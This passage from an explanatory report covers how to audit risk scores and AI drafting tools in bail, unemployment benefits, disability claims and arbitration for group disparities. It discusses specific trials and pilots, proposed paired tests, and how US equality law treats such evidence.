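| | People | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-white men | 734 | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 757 | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21% | 8% |
| White women | 246 | 21% | 21% |

Among men, the gap between non-white and White defendants was 4.5 points without the score and 3.3 points with it. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from about 10 points narrower to 8 points wider, so the trial could have missed a large increase or decrease in racial disparity. Imai and colleagues also compared men they estimated to be equally risky and found no significant effect on the racial gap.

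The gap between men and women may have widened, and the widening was significant when Imai and colleagues grouped people by their estimated risk of violent crime. In the raw counts, almost all of the fall in cash bail for women was among non-white women, but the researchers thought there were too few women to analyse by race.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail for non-white defendants, and to more mistakes about them overall. Letting judges override the tool therefore seems to have protected these defendants, whereas overrides in Kentucky worked against Black defendants. A court that forbids overrides to reduce disparity could make it worse.

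### Utah and the triage score

A second trial of the same assessment showed a clearer effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The researchers randomized defendants instead of cases, and judges made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the assessment and 24% when they did. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

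The paper's figures also imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the assessment were arrested again within two years, compared with 17% in the group with it, a difference that chance could explain. The assessment therefore led to more releases without a detectable rise in new arrests, although the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 2 percentage points.

In both Wisconsin and Utah, the tool recommended something stricter than simple release in about 35% of cases. Without seeing its advice, Wisconsin judges imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, while Utah judges imposed bail or detention in 82%. The tool was stricter than the judges in Wisconsin and far more lenient than those in Utah, where its advice could have changed many more decisions. But Utah judges followed only 28% of the release recommendations they saw. A court can't assume that a tool will affect its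 judges as it affected judges elsewhere.

Imai and colleagues also argue that risk scores answer an incomplete question. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to have a new arrest after release, but not whether bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk if released, and cash bail would lower it to 10% for one and leave it at 40% for the other. Their scores are identical, but bail would do much more good in one case. The researchers divide defendants into four types:

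| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest if given cash bail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A triage score would estimate the probability of each type, and a court would then decide how bad each combination of decision and outcome is. The court could, for example, count cash bail for a safe defendant as worse than cash bail for a preventable one, although neither is arrested again. The paper sets out this framework but doesn't build a score that courts could use.

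Nobody can observe a person's type, because each defendant receives only one decision. The researchers therefore compare people who received different decisions but were otherwise similar, which works only if the researchers know everything relevant that the judges knew. That assumption is plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges read, but would be implausible in a court where judges meet defendants in person. They must also assume that the value of a decision is a sum of separate terms, one for what happened and one for what would have happened otherwise.

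Whether the Utah judges did better with the assessment depends on these values. The more harmful the researchers assumed cash bail to be, the more often they preferred decisions made with the assessment, because the assessment led judges to impose cash bail less often.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The Wisconsin and Utah trials tested scores with a short recommendation. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built to help judges in Pakistan's trial courts with research and writing. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, around half of the country's trial judges, to three groups.

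| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra prompts per judge, compared with no access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use it in judicial work | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | 25 |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law | – |

Training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. To limit spillover, the researchers gave each judge a password-protected account, banned sharing and watched for suspicious changes of IP address.

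Mehmood and colleagues' best-known result is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who received JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024, rather than comparing the randomized groups of judges directly. In the median district, this share was about 20%, and the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year. Participating judges were randomly assigned to receive the tool, but the number of participants in each district was not random. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison of judges would be, although the districts looked similar beforehand.

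The effect is also surprisingly large. If only the 20% of judges with the tool worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases to raise the district's total by 6.3%, yet they logged in only about 1.5 times a week on average. Some of the gain may have come from colleagues who learned from them, or from differences between districts unrelated to JudgeGPT.

Faster decisions did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. This figure covers only appeals within the trial courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.

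Mehmood and colleagues looked for bias by having a language model rate the wording of roughly 4,000 judges' opinions for hostility to women and for favouring Islam. The judges had submitted these opinions, which dated from before and after the trial began. The researchers found no clear effect of JudgeGPT on either rating, and they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out bias in the decisions themselves.

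Wording is weaker evidence of bias than outcomes. A judge can rule against women more often in perfectly neutral language. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seemed to influence them. Mehmood and colleagues adjusted their ratings for which way the case went, which is a sensible way to separate tone from result but also removes any bias in the result from the ratings. JudgeGPT may also improve a judge's language without changing the judge's mind. If it replaced insulting remarks with polite ones, the opinions would look fairer even if women lost just as often.

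A stronger test would compare how often women and men won similar cases before judges with and without the tool. It would need the outcomes of all those judges' cases, not just the opinions they chose to submit.

### From risk scores to drafted reasons

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have changed judges' decisions only modestly, if at all, but they rely heavily on the Wisconsin trial. Their review mainly covers work published up to 2025, before the Utah paper. In Utah, releases increased from 18% to 24%, which suggests that a score can have a substantial effect where judges are much harsher than the score advises.

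The non-randomized evidence is also less settled than that conclusion implies. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies that associated risk tools with 0.63 times the odds of incarceration. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%, a large change, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also reported a lack of good studies.

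None of this shows how judges will respond to a tool that drafts their reasons, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left such tools out of their review. A judge can reject a risk score by choosing a different option but has to write a new ruling to reject a draft, so a busy official may accept a doubtful draft to avoid the work. A draft also mentions only some of the facts and presents arguments for one side, so it could influence even a judge who reads it carefully.

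A judge who decides first and then asks an AI tool for help with the wording may be influenced very little. Mehmood and colleagues found that targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text and less for writing whole passages. The effect of a drafting tool may therefore depend on when officials see the draft and what they ask the tool to do.

An advice trial could test whether an AI draft influences officials' decisions by having every official record a provisional decision, then showing the draft to a randomly chosen half before they all make a final decision. If the officials who see the draft change their minds more often than the others, and usually towards its conclusion, the draft is influencing outcomes as well as saving time.

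A vignette experiment could also randomize which side the draft supports. If officials refuse a claim 60% of the time when the draft argues for refusal and 40% when it argues for approval, the draft's position has changed the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. If the researchers also vary the claimant's name, they can see whether officials correct bad drafts more often for one group than another. Giving officials deliberately wrong drafts in pending cases would be unethical, so this test needs made-up or closed cases.

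## Testing tools in benefits decisions and dispute resolution

US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Colorado's employment department alone holds records of more than 3.3 million questions about why a claimant left a job, from claims filed since January 2022.

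The volume of benefits claims makes small disparities much easier to detect. If an office approves half its claims, an advice trial needs just under 10,000 claims per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point change in the approval rate. The whole Utah bail trial had about that many defendants, but a large benefits office can decide that many claims in weeks.

The files are shorter than in a criminal case. An unemployment file may contain only the worker's account, the employer's reply and a few follow-up answers. Short files take little work to prepare for a paired test, but a stray phrase in the worker's own words can greatly affect the result.

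Benefits offices can also have a benchmark that bail courts lack. Federal and state quality teams regularly review a random sample of unemployment decisions. A reviewer can check a refusal as easily as an approval, which greatly reduces the selective labels problem. Some of the problem remains because the reviewer sees only the file, and a worker who didn't know that a fact mattered may never have written it down.

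Successful appeals are a worse benchmark because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose an office wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people with lawyers and 100 without. If 60 people with lawyers and 20 without appeal, and all of them win, the appeal records will show three times as many errors for people with lawyers, although the office made the same number for each group.

Judge-assignment designs can work well where claims go to whichever official is next in line. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes wide and persistent disparities between the roughly 1,500 judges who hear US disability appeals. The Social Security Administration reads federal law as barring units that specialize in one type of case, so judges in the same office should see similar mixes of claims. The auditor would still have to check how each office assigns claims.

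### What to vary in a claimant's file

Any audit should test for the effects of race and sex, but benefits claimants also differ in how well they write, what language they speak and whether anyone helps them.

| Factor | Change to make in the file | When it might legitimately matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing quality | Add spelling mistakes and tell events out of order, keeping every fact | When the account becomes too unclear to decide on |
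| Language | Record a preference for Spanish, or mark the statement as a translation | When the person misunderstood a notice in English |
| Representation | Put a lawyer's letterhead on the same text | Rarely |
| Disability | Mention a condition unrelated to the claim | In disability claims, or when someone left a job for health reasons |
| Employer size | Change a café with six staff to a national restaurant chain | When a law applies only above a certain number of staff |

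A test that changes only one detail of a file can miss much of the advantage of having a lawyer. Lawyers find evidence, meet deadlines and may turn down weak cases. A study of past records would combine these effects with that of the lawyer's letterhead, while a paired test would isolate the letterhead, which may be the smallest part of the advantage. An auditor could add a third version of the file with the extra evidence a lawyer would typically have found. If the tool approves that version more often, it may be working properly, but the result would show how much unrepresented claimants lose when nobody asks them for that evidence.

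Software may also have written part of the file. The National Academies scheduled a workshop for April 2026 on how AI that creates or edits medical records might affect the evidence in disability claims. An auditor could therefore give a tool two write-ups of the same medical appointment, one by the doctor and one by the doctor's software.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's unemployment office on a tool that drafts follow-up questions but doesn't recommend whether to pay a claim. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to question one or both of them before deciding the claim, which can take weeks. One language model suggests topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these or types an instruction, and a second model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

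The office required all claims data to stay on computers it controlled, so the researchers used small open models (LLaMA-3 8B) instead of the strongest commercial ones. They trained the question-writing model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by some of the office's most experienced adjudicators.

Eight adjudicators then wrote questions for closed claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it after a random start. The researchers drew 200 claims and assigned each to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. They collected 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

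Each adjudicator had to work both with and without the tool, because eight people are too few, and differ too much, for a useful comparison of four who used it with four who did not.

Six reviewers from the office's quality team and senior management compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and said which would be better to send. The questionnaires came from the two arms of the trial, a third set of drafts straight from the model, and those the office had originally sent. In the table, a p-value below 0.05 means the difference is statistically significant.

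| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjudicator with the tool, against unaided adjudicator | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Model alone, against the original questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 0.1 |
| Unaided adjudicator, against the original questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with the tool, against the model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool | Below 0.001 |

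Adjudicators without the tool beat the old records by a slightly larger margin than the model did. An office that had compared the model only with its old records would have missed this and probably bought it. Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons for the adjudicators' result: the eight may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog, and people tend to take more care when they know someone is studying them. Magesh and colleagues call the model's lead over the old questionnaires a substantial improvement, but it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

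The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. That seems generous, since the reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). It may have sped up some simple claims, but in complex ones the time spent editing cancelled out the time saved on writing. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators sent follow-up questions in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it didn't lead them to question more people.

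All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but only half thought it saved them time. They accepted its draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost completely 1% of the time. These rates are some evidence against rubber-stamping, at least among experienced staff in a study. Staff with a backlog of claims might edit less.

The most hopeful result is that the tool may reduce differences in quality between adjudicators' drafts. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts well below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. But this evidence comes from only two people, and the researchers grouped them by an opinion they gave after using the tool. The trial also measured only the quality of the questions. Nobody sent the questions or decided the claims again, so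 the trial cannot show whether the tool would make different adjudicators more likely to reach the same decision.

The researchers made sure their sample included claimants of different races, ethnicities, genders and language preferences, but they didn't report results by group. A larger trial with the same design could show, for example, whether the extra questions went mainly to people who had asked for Spanish, and whether reviewers thought those questions were good.

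### Nevada's tool and its 90% requirement

Nevada's tool covers a later and more consequential step. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, a referee hears the appeal by video, and software transcribes the hearing. Google's system compares the transcript with state and federal law and relevant cases, then writes a recommended decision for the referee to check.

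Accounts of its progress conflict. In Route Fifty's 2025 article, the employment department's chief information officer described the system as already in use and said that work that once took hours now took five minutes. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the department was still preparing to launch it "in the coming weeks", after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some documents. The department's director said these problems were fixed. It is unclear whether the department has since started using the tool on live appeals.

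The promised time savings are uncertain too. The information officer expected referees to check a draft in three to five minutes, but a department spokesperson later said 10 to 30. The tool takes another five minutes to write the ruling, so the total is 15 to 35 minutes. A simple appeal can take as little as 10 minutes without AI, so the tool would save time mainly on complex cases, where a hurried check is riskiest.

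Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers must judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. A single figure like this can hide very different results for different people. In this invented test, the tool meets the requirement exactly:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Tool and referee agree | 740 | 160 | 900 |
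| Tool refuses, referee would approve | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Tool approves, referee would refuse | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Agreement rate | 92.5% | 80% | 90% |

The tool's decision differs from the referee's in one in 13 appeals from Group A and one in five from Group B. The direction of these differences matters even more. They cancel out in Group A, but in Group B the tool approves 30 fewer people than the referee would, which lowers the approval rate by 15 percentage points.

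It could be worse. If a group brings a share q of all appeals, 90% agreement overall is compatible with an agreement rate in that group as low as

1 − 0.10/q

or 50% for a group that brings a fifth of appeals. For a group that brings a tenth of them, the tool could be wrong every time.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If 90% of appeals fail, a program that refused every appeal would agree with the referees 90% of the time, but it would refuse everyone who deserved to win. The department should therefore report agreement separately for appeals the referees would grant and those they would refuse.

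Knowing how often two referees agree with each other would also help. A tool that agrees with one referee on 90% of appeals is doing as well as anyone could expect if two referees agree on only 88%, but it is making many avoidable mistakes if they agree on 98%. Referees should decide the test appeals before they see the tool's ruling, because a written ruling can anchor their decisions and raise the agreement rate without making the tool more accurate.

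Even perfect agreement with past decisions would not show that a tool is fair, because those decisions are a poor standard where benefits offices make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite federal data in which 44% of food stamp denials were incorrect.

A paired test could find problems that an agreement rate misses. Nevada's tool works from a transcript, which is an unusual weak point. If the transcription software makes more errors with some accents, the tool will receive a worse record of some people's evidence, even if it would treat identical transcripts the same way. An auditor could have speakers with different accents read the same testimony aloud, pass the recordings through the whole system and compare the rulings, since testing written transcripts alone would miss these errors.

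### Social Security's tools

The US Social Security Administration says it has used software in disability cases for more than 20 years. Most of its tools do not recommend an outcome. The agency now calls this technology "super intelligence" on its web page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which links to a public inventory of its uses.

The Social Security Administration's best-documented tool is Insight, which checks written disability decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. It can flag, for example, a decision that cites an age-related rule that doesn't fit the claimant's date of birth. Staff at the appeals level have had Insight since late 2017 and those at the hearings level since late 2018. The agency's inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024) also lists IMAGEN, which analyses the language of medical evidence. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial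 intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving IMAGEN.

Insight needs a different kind of audit from a tool that drafts rulings, because its alerts change nothing unless someone acts on them. The auditor should check whether Insight misses errors more often in some claimants' decisions than in others', and whether staff correct the errors it finds equally often for all claimants. The auditor should also check whether Insight is better at spotting wrongly granted claims than wrongly refused ones, since that could make decisions harsher while reducing the number of errors.

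According to Glaze and colleagues, the agency's internal studies associated Insight with better and faster work, but formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Staff who choose to use a new tool may already be more careful than those who don't, so the association could exist even if Insight had no effect. A trial that gave Insight to randomly chosen offices first would have shown whether it caused the improvement, but such a trial is much harder to run once everyone has the tool.

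Other Social Security models change the order in which people are served. One estimated each pending case's chance of ending in an award, and staff generally worked on the most likely cases first. The agency kept the estimates from adjudicators to avoid influencing them. The model predicted that about 10% of cases would succeed, when the usual rate was 2.5% to 3%, but it still helped move likely awards up the queue.

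Such a model decides no claims, so an audit that compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong with it. But waiting is a serious harm. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision on their disability claims. If the model underestimates the chances of people with poorly documented conditions, they will wait longer even if they eventually win. The auditor should therefore compare waiting times among people who eventually won.

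### A welfare model in Amsterdam

Some benefits tools pick out people to investigate. Amsterdam built one called Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. It used 15 characteristics, none of which was nationality or gender. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 and reported that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. They also reported that the city reduced this gap by giving some training cases more weight.

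The correction did not last in a live pilot in 2023, when the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the model. A sound audit of past cases can therefore fail to predict how a model will treat new applicants. Agencies should repeat their measurements after launch. They should also investigate some randomly chosen applications as well as the flagged ones, because otherwise they will not learn whom the model overlooks.

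### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Audits are harder in arbitration. Awards are usually private, so outsiders can't assemble the records for a regression. Each case has at least two sides with opposing interests, and some companies appear repeatedly while their opponents appear once. An arbitration provider may also need the consent of everyone involved to run an advice trial, which a benefits office may be able to run on its own authority.

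The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how its tool for two-party, documents-only construction disputes works:

1. Both parties agree to use it and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The tool summarizes these, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. It analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
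4. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator checks, revises if necessary and issues.

The parties never see the tool's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the draft overlooks evidence, only the arbitrator can notice before the award becomes final. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

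The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). The association then tested the tool on more than 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the roles. The arbitrators said they reviewed the material 30% to 50% faster than usual.

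The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and resolution times 20% to 25% shorter. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association's October 2025 publication, attributes similar figures to early testing, and the tool had issued no awards by March 2026. The association published these savings without an error rate or any comparison of how different kinds of party fared. It knew how human arbitrators had decided the disputes behind the simulated cases, so it could have measured how often the tool reached a different result and whether the differences favoured larger companies.

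This matters because, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. The step in which parties correct the summaries could help them by letting them fix misunderstandings, but it could also put them at a greater disadvantage. A construction lawyer will probably spot that a summary omits a notice of delay, while a roofer without a lawyer may not know that the notice matters.

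The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict an outcome from one party's submission. This gives companies that arbitrate often a further advantage, because a company with hundreds of disputes could try many versions of an argument in it and learn which wording works best. The next planned use of the AI arbitrator is in disputes between health insurers and medical providers, where the same insurers are likely to appear repeatedly.

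The association appoints arbitrators for these cases in rotation, which would help an auditor because it is close to random assignment if conflicts of interest rarely change the order. After several hundred awards, researchers could compare how often each arbitrator changes the tool's draft, and for whom, and could identify any arbitrator who never changes it.

Public online tribunals are easier to study. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims and condominium disputes online and publishes its decisions, so anyone can compare the results of people with and without representation. Magistrates in Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals have a tool that summarizes the facts. An auditor could test it by submitting the same claim in fluent and in halting English and counting how many of the important facts appear in each summary.

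### A proposed paired test for an arbitration tool

This test is a proposal, using invented figures, for a tool like the AI arbitrator. It starts with 300 closed construction disputes that were not among the awards used to train the tool. A construction lawyer first removes any dispute in which a company's size or lack of a lawyer could legally matter. The auditor then prepares four versions of each file:

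| Version | What changes for one party |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing: a large company with a lawyer and a well-written submission |
| Writing | The same facts and arguments in clumsy prose with spelling mistakes |
| Representation | The owner signs the submission instead of a lawyer |
| Size | The company is a family business with five staff |

The changes apply to the claimant in half the disputes and to its opponent in the other half. This prevents a general tendency to favour claimants from looking like a bias against small companies. The outcome is the percentage of the disputed money that goes to the party whose details changed.

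The tool runs five times on each version, making 6,000 runs. Suppose its answers to an identical file have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the true effect of a change has a standard deviation of 8 points across files. The formula from the section on paired tests then gives a standard error of

√[(8² + 2 × 6²/5) / 300] = 0.51 points

and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 point either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out an average loss of 2 points, which is $1,200 on a $60,000 dispute.

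In a fifth version, which addresses repeat players, the auditor would replace the name of a company that often arbitrates with an invented name and change nothing else. If the recommended award changes, the tool may be drawing on the company's earlier cases, which the opposing party has probably never seen.

The auditor should run the files twice, once with the tool's summaries uncorrected and once after a lawyer has corrected them. If a badly written submission loses 4 points in the first run and none in the second, the score depends on whether the parties catch the tool's mistakes, and parties without lawyers are the least likely to catch them.

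Finally, the test has to include the human arbitrators. The auditor would plant the same error, such as ignoring an $8,000 change that the customer had approved in writing, in draft awards for closed disputes. The auditor would then randomly assign each file to describe the party harmed by the error as either a large company with a lawyer or a small one without. If arbitrators catch 80% of the errors that harm the large companies and 60% of those that harm the small ones, their review adds its own disparity. Detecting a gap that large would take about 80 drafts of each kind, and more if each arbitrator reviews many of them.

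The association could run all of this on its own files. An outsider could run a smaller version on invented disputes through the Resolution Simulator, if its terms allow. The simulator receives only one side of the case, however. Whoever runs the test would have to repeat it regularly, because the association feeds arbitrators' corrections back into the tool. If arbitrators correct errors more often for parties with lawyers, the tool could gradually come to work better for those parties.

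## When a disparity breaks equality law

An audit can show that a tool's results differ between groups without showing that anyone broke the law. Equality laws mostly recognize two kinds of claim. To prove intentional discrimination, a claimant must show that a protected trait such as race was a reason for the decision. To prove disparate impact, which European and British lawyers call indirect discrimination, a claimant must show that a neutral rule burdens one group more, and the rule is then lawful only if its user can justify it. The same audit finding may therefore be strong evidence for one claim and nearly useless for the other.

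| Audit finding | As evidence of intentional discrimination | As evidence of disparate impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output changes when only the person's race changes | Strong on cause, disputed on intent | Rarely needed |
| Approval rates differ between groups in the tool's logs | Weak, unless the pattern is extreme | A starting point |
| One input causes most of the gap and does not predict entitlement | Weak | Strong, because it identifies the rule and undermines the justification |
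| Another tool is equally accurate and has a smaller gap | Weak | Strong, because it offers an alternative |
| Officials override the tool more often against one group | Moderate, because they may have seen something the records omit | A starting point |
| Identical files get different answers, equally often in every group | None | None |

### The American rule on intent

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the "equal protection of the laws". In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a government rule with a disproportionate effect violates this guarantee only if it also has a discriminatory purpose, which the challenger must prove.

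Officials rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose, so courts look for indirect evidence. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for affordable housing. The Supreme Court listed evidence that could reveal such a purpose, including the history of a decision, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure and what officials said at the time.

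Statistics alone can be enough only if the pattern is extreme. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco gave permits to all but one of the white laundry owners who applied and to none of the more than 200 Chinese applicants.

A government can know that its policy creates a disparity without intending that disparity. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the state gave veterans priority for government jobs, which overwhelmingly helped men. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because Massachusetts had adopted it "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" that effect.

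Most audit findings are weak evidence for a constitutional claim, which requires proof of intent. Suppose a benefits office learns that its tool refuses more people in Group B, and keeps the tool because it saves time. Under *Feeney*, that is not enough to prove intent. The claim would be stronger if the office had also departed from its usual procedure by dropping its own accuracy requirement to launch the tool.

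### *McCleskey v. Kemp*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is the leading decision on whether statistics can prove discrimination in sentencing. In 1978, a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and recommended the death penalty. McCleskey argued that race had affected the sentence. His main evidence was a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

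| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought the death penalty | Defendant received it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |

When the victim was white, Black defendants were almost three times as likely as white defendants to be sentenced to death. Yet the overall death sentence rate was lower for Black defendants (4%) than for white defendants (7%), because most Black defendants had killed Black people, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence. The totals alone could have suggested that the system favoured Black defendants.

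Baldus and his colleagues collected 230 nonracial variables that might explain the pattern. In a regression with 39 of them, killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, while being a Black defendant multiplied them by only 1.1. The Court described the first figure as 4.3 "times as likely", which confuses odds with probability. In the moderately serious cases, where race mattered most, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. That is 2.4 times the probability but 3.1 times the odds.

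Baldus testified that race had little effect in the most serious murders, because almost everyone agreed on the sentence. Race mattered when decision-makers had a real choice, and Baldus placed McCleskey's case among those. The mock-jury and AI experiments similarly suggest that extralegal details matter most when a case could reasonably be decided more than one way.

The federal trial court rejected the study. It found gaps in the data and noted that the effect of race became less significant when the researchers added 20 more variables to the largest model. It also complained that this model did "not predict the outcome in half of the cases", because its r² was below 0.5. The court misunderstood r², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, not how many cases it gets right. Only around 5% of the defendants received a death sentence, so a model that predicted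 a lesser sentence for everybody would have been right about 95% of the time.

The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. Justice Powell's majority opinion held that he had to prove discriminatory purpose by the people who decided his own case. The Court had accepted statistics as proof in disputes about hiring and about choosing people for jury service, but it gave several reasons for treating death sentences differently:

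- An employer's decisions over many years can reveal its policy, whereas the Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of different juries.
- Each jury could consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime, so there was no common standard for comparing cases.
- An employer can explain a disparity, but a state cannot call jurors to testify about why they voted for death.
- Criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court wanted "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

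The point about explanations is only partly convincing. Georgia could not question the jurors, but it could challenge the researchers' data and methods, and the trial-level court had accepted many such criticisms.

McCleskey also argued that the risk of racial bias made his sentence cruel and unusual punishment. The majority replied that this argument had no clear limit, because prisoners could then bring similar claims about ordinary prison terms, the sex of a judge or even a defendant's looks. For the last example, it cited mock-jury experiments on physical attractiveness. In dissent, Justice Brennan called this reasoning "a fear of too much justice". Powell later told a biographer that he would change his vote.

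### Whether a paired test would be stronger proof

A paired test on one tool avoids most of the weaknesses that the U.S. Supreme Court identified in the Baldus study.

| Objection to the Baldus study | Does it apply to a paired test? |
| --- | --- |
| Many different juries made the decisions | No, if every output came from the same version of the same tool |
| No two murder cases are exact duplicates | No, because the auditor creates duplicates that differ in one detail |
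| Average results do not show what happened to McCleskey | Less, because the auditor can test the person's own file |
| The state cannot ask jurors for their reasons | Less, because the agency can rerun the tool to test other explanations |
| Discretion requires exceptionally clear proof | Yes, if a judge makes the final decision |

Testing a defendant's own file is the biggest improvement, but it may not settle what happened in that case. Suppose a tool recommends prison in 90 of 100 runs with the defendant's real details, and in 60 of 100 when only the race is changed. Race clearly affects the tool's answers on this file. But the court used only one run, and that run might have recommended prison even with the race changed. If it did recommend prison, the probability that race made the difference is between 33% and 44%. It is 33% if changing the race never turns a recommendation against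 prison into one for it, and 44% if every run that recommends against prison after the change would have recommended prison before it.

This does not necessarily defeat the claim. Under *Arlington Heights*, once someone proves that race was one motive for a decision, the government must show that it would have made the same decision without that motive. A test result like this would make that hard to show, although the government could argue that the judge would have chosen prison without seeing the recommendation. To answer that argument, the auditor would need an advice trial, or at least evidence of how often judges follow the tool.

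A paired test can show that race caused the output, but it is harder to show that anyone had a discriminatory purpose. The developer may not have noticed the effect, the court may have bought the tool to save time, and the judge may not have known that the advice depended on race. On a strict reading of *Feeney*, none of them would then have acted because of race.

This defence becomes much weaker once an agency has seen the result. Massachusetts knew its job policy would favour men, but the policy depended on military service. An agency that keeps using a tool after learning that it treats the same file differently by race is knowingly applying a process that depends on race. The case against the agency is strongest when the tool has race as an explicit input, because US courts already treat an express racial classification as suspect without separate proof of hostility. It is weaker if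 the test changed only a name, since the agency can argue that the tool responded to the social class the name suggested.

Paired tests fit statutes that prohibit treating someone worse "because of" race better than they fit the constitutional rule. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court explained that the test for this kind of cause is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, as a paired test does.

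### Disparate impact in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by employers. It does not cover criminal sentencing or public benefits, but most American law on disparate impact comes from it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

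Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

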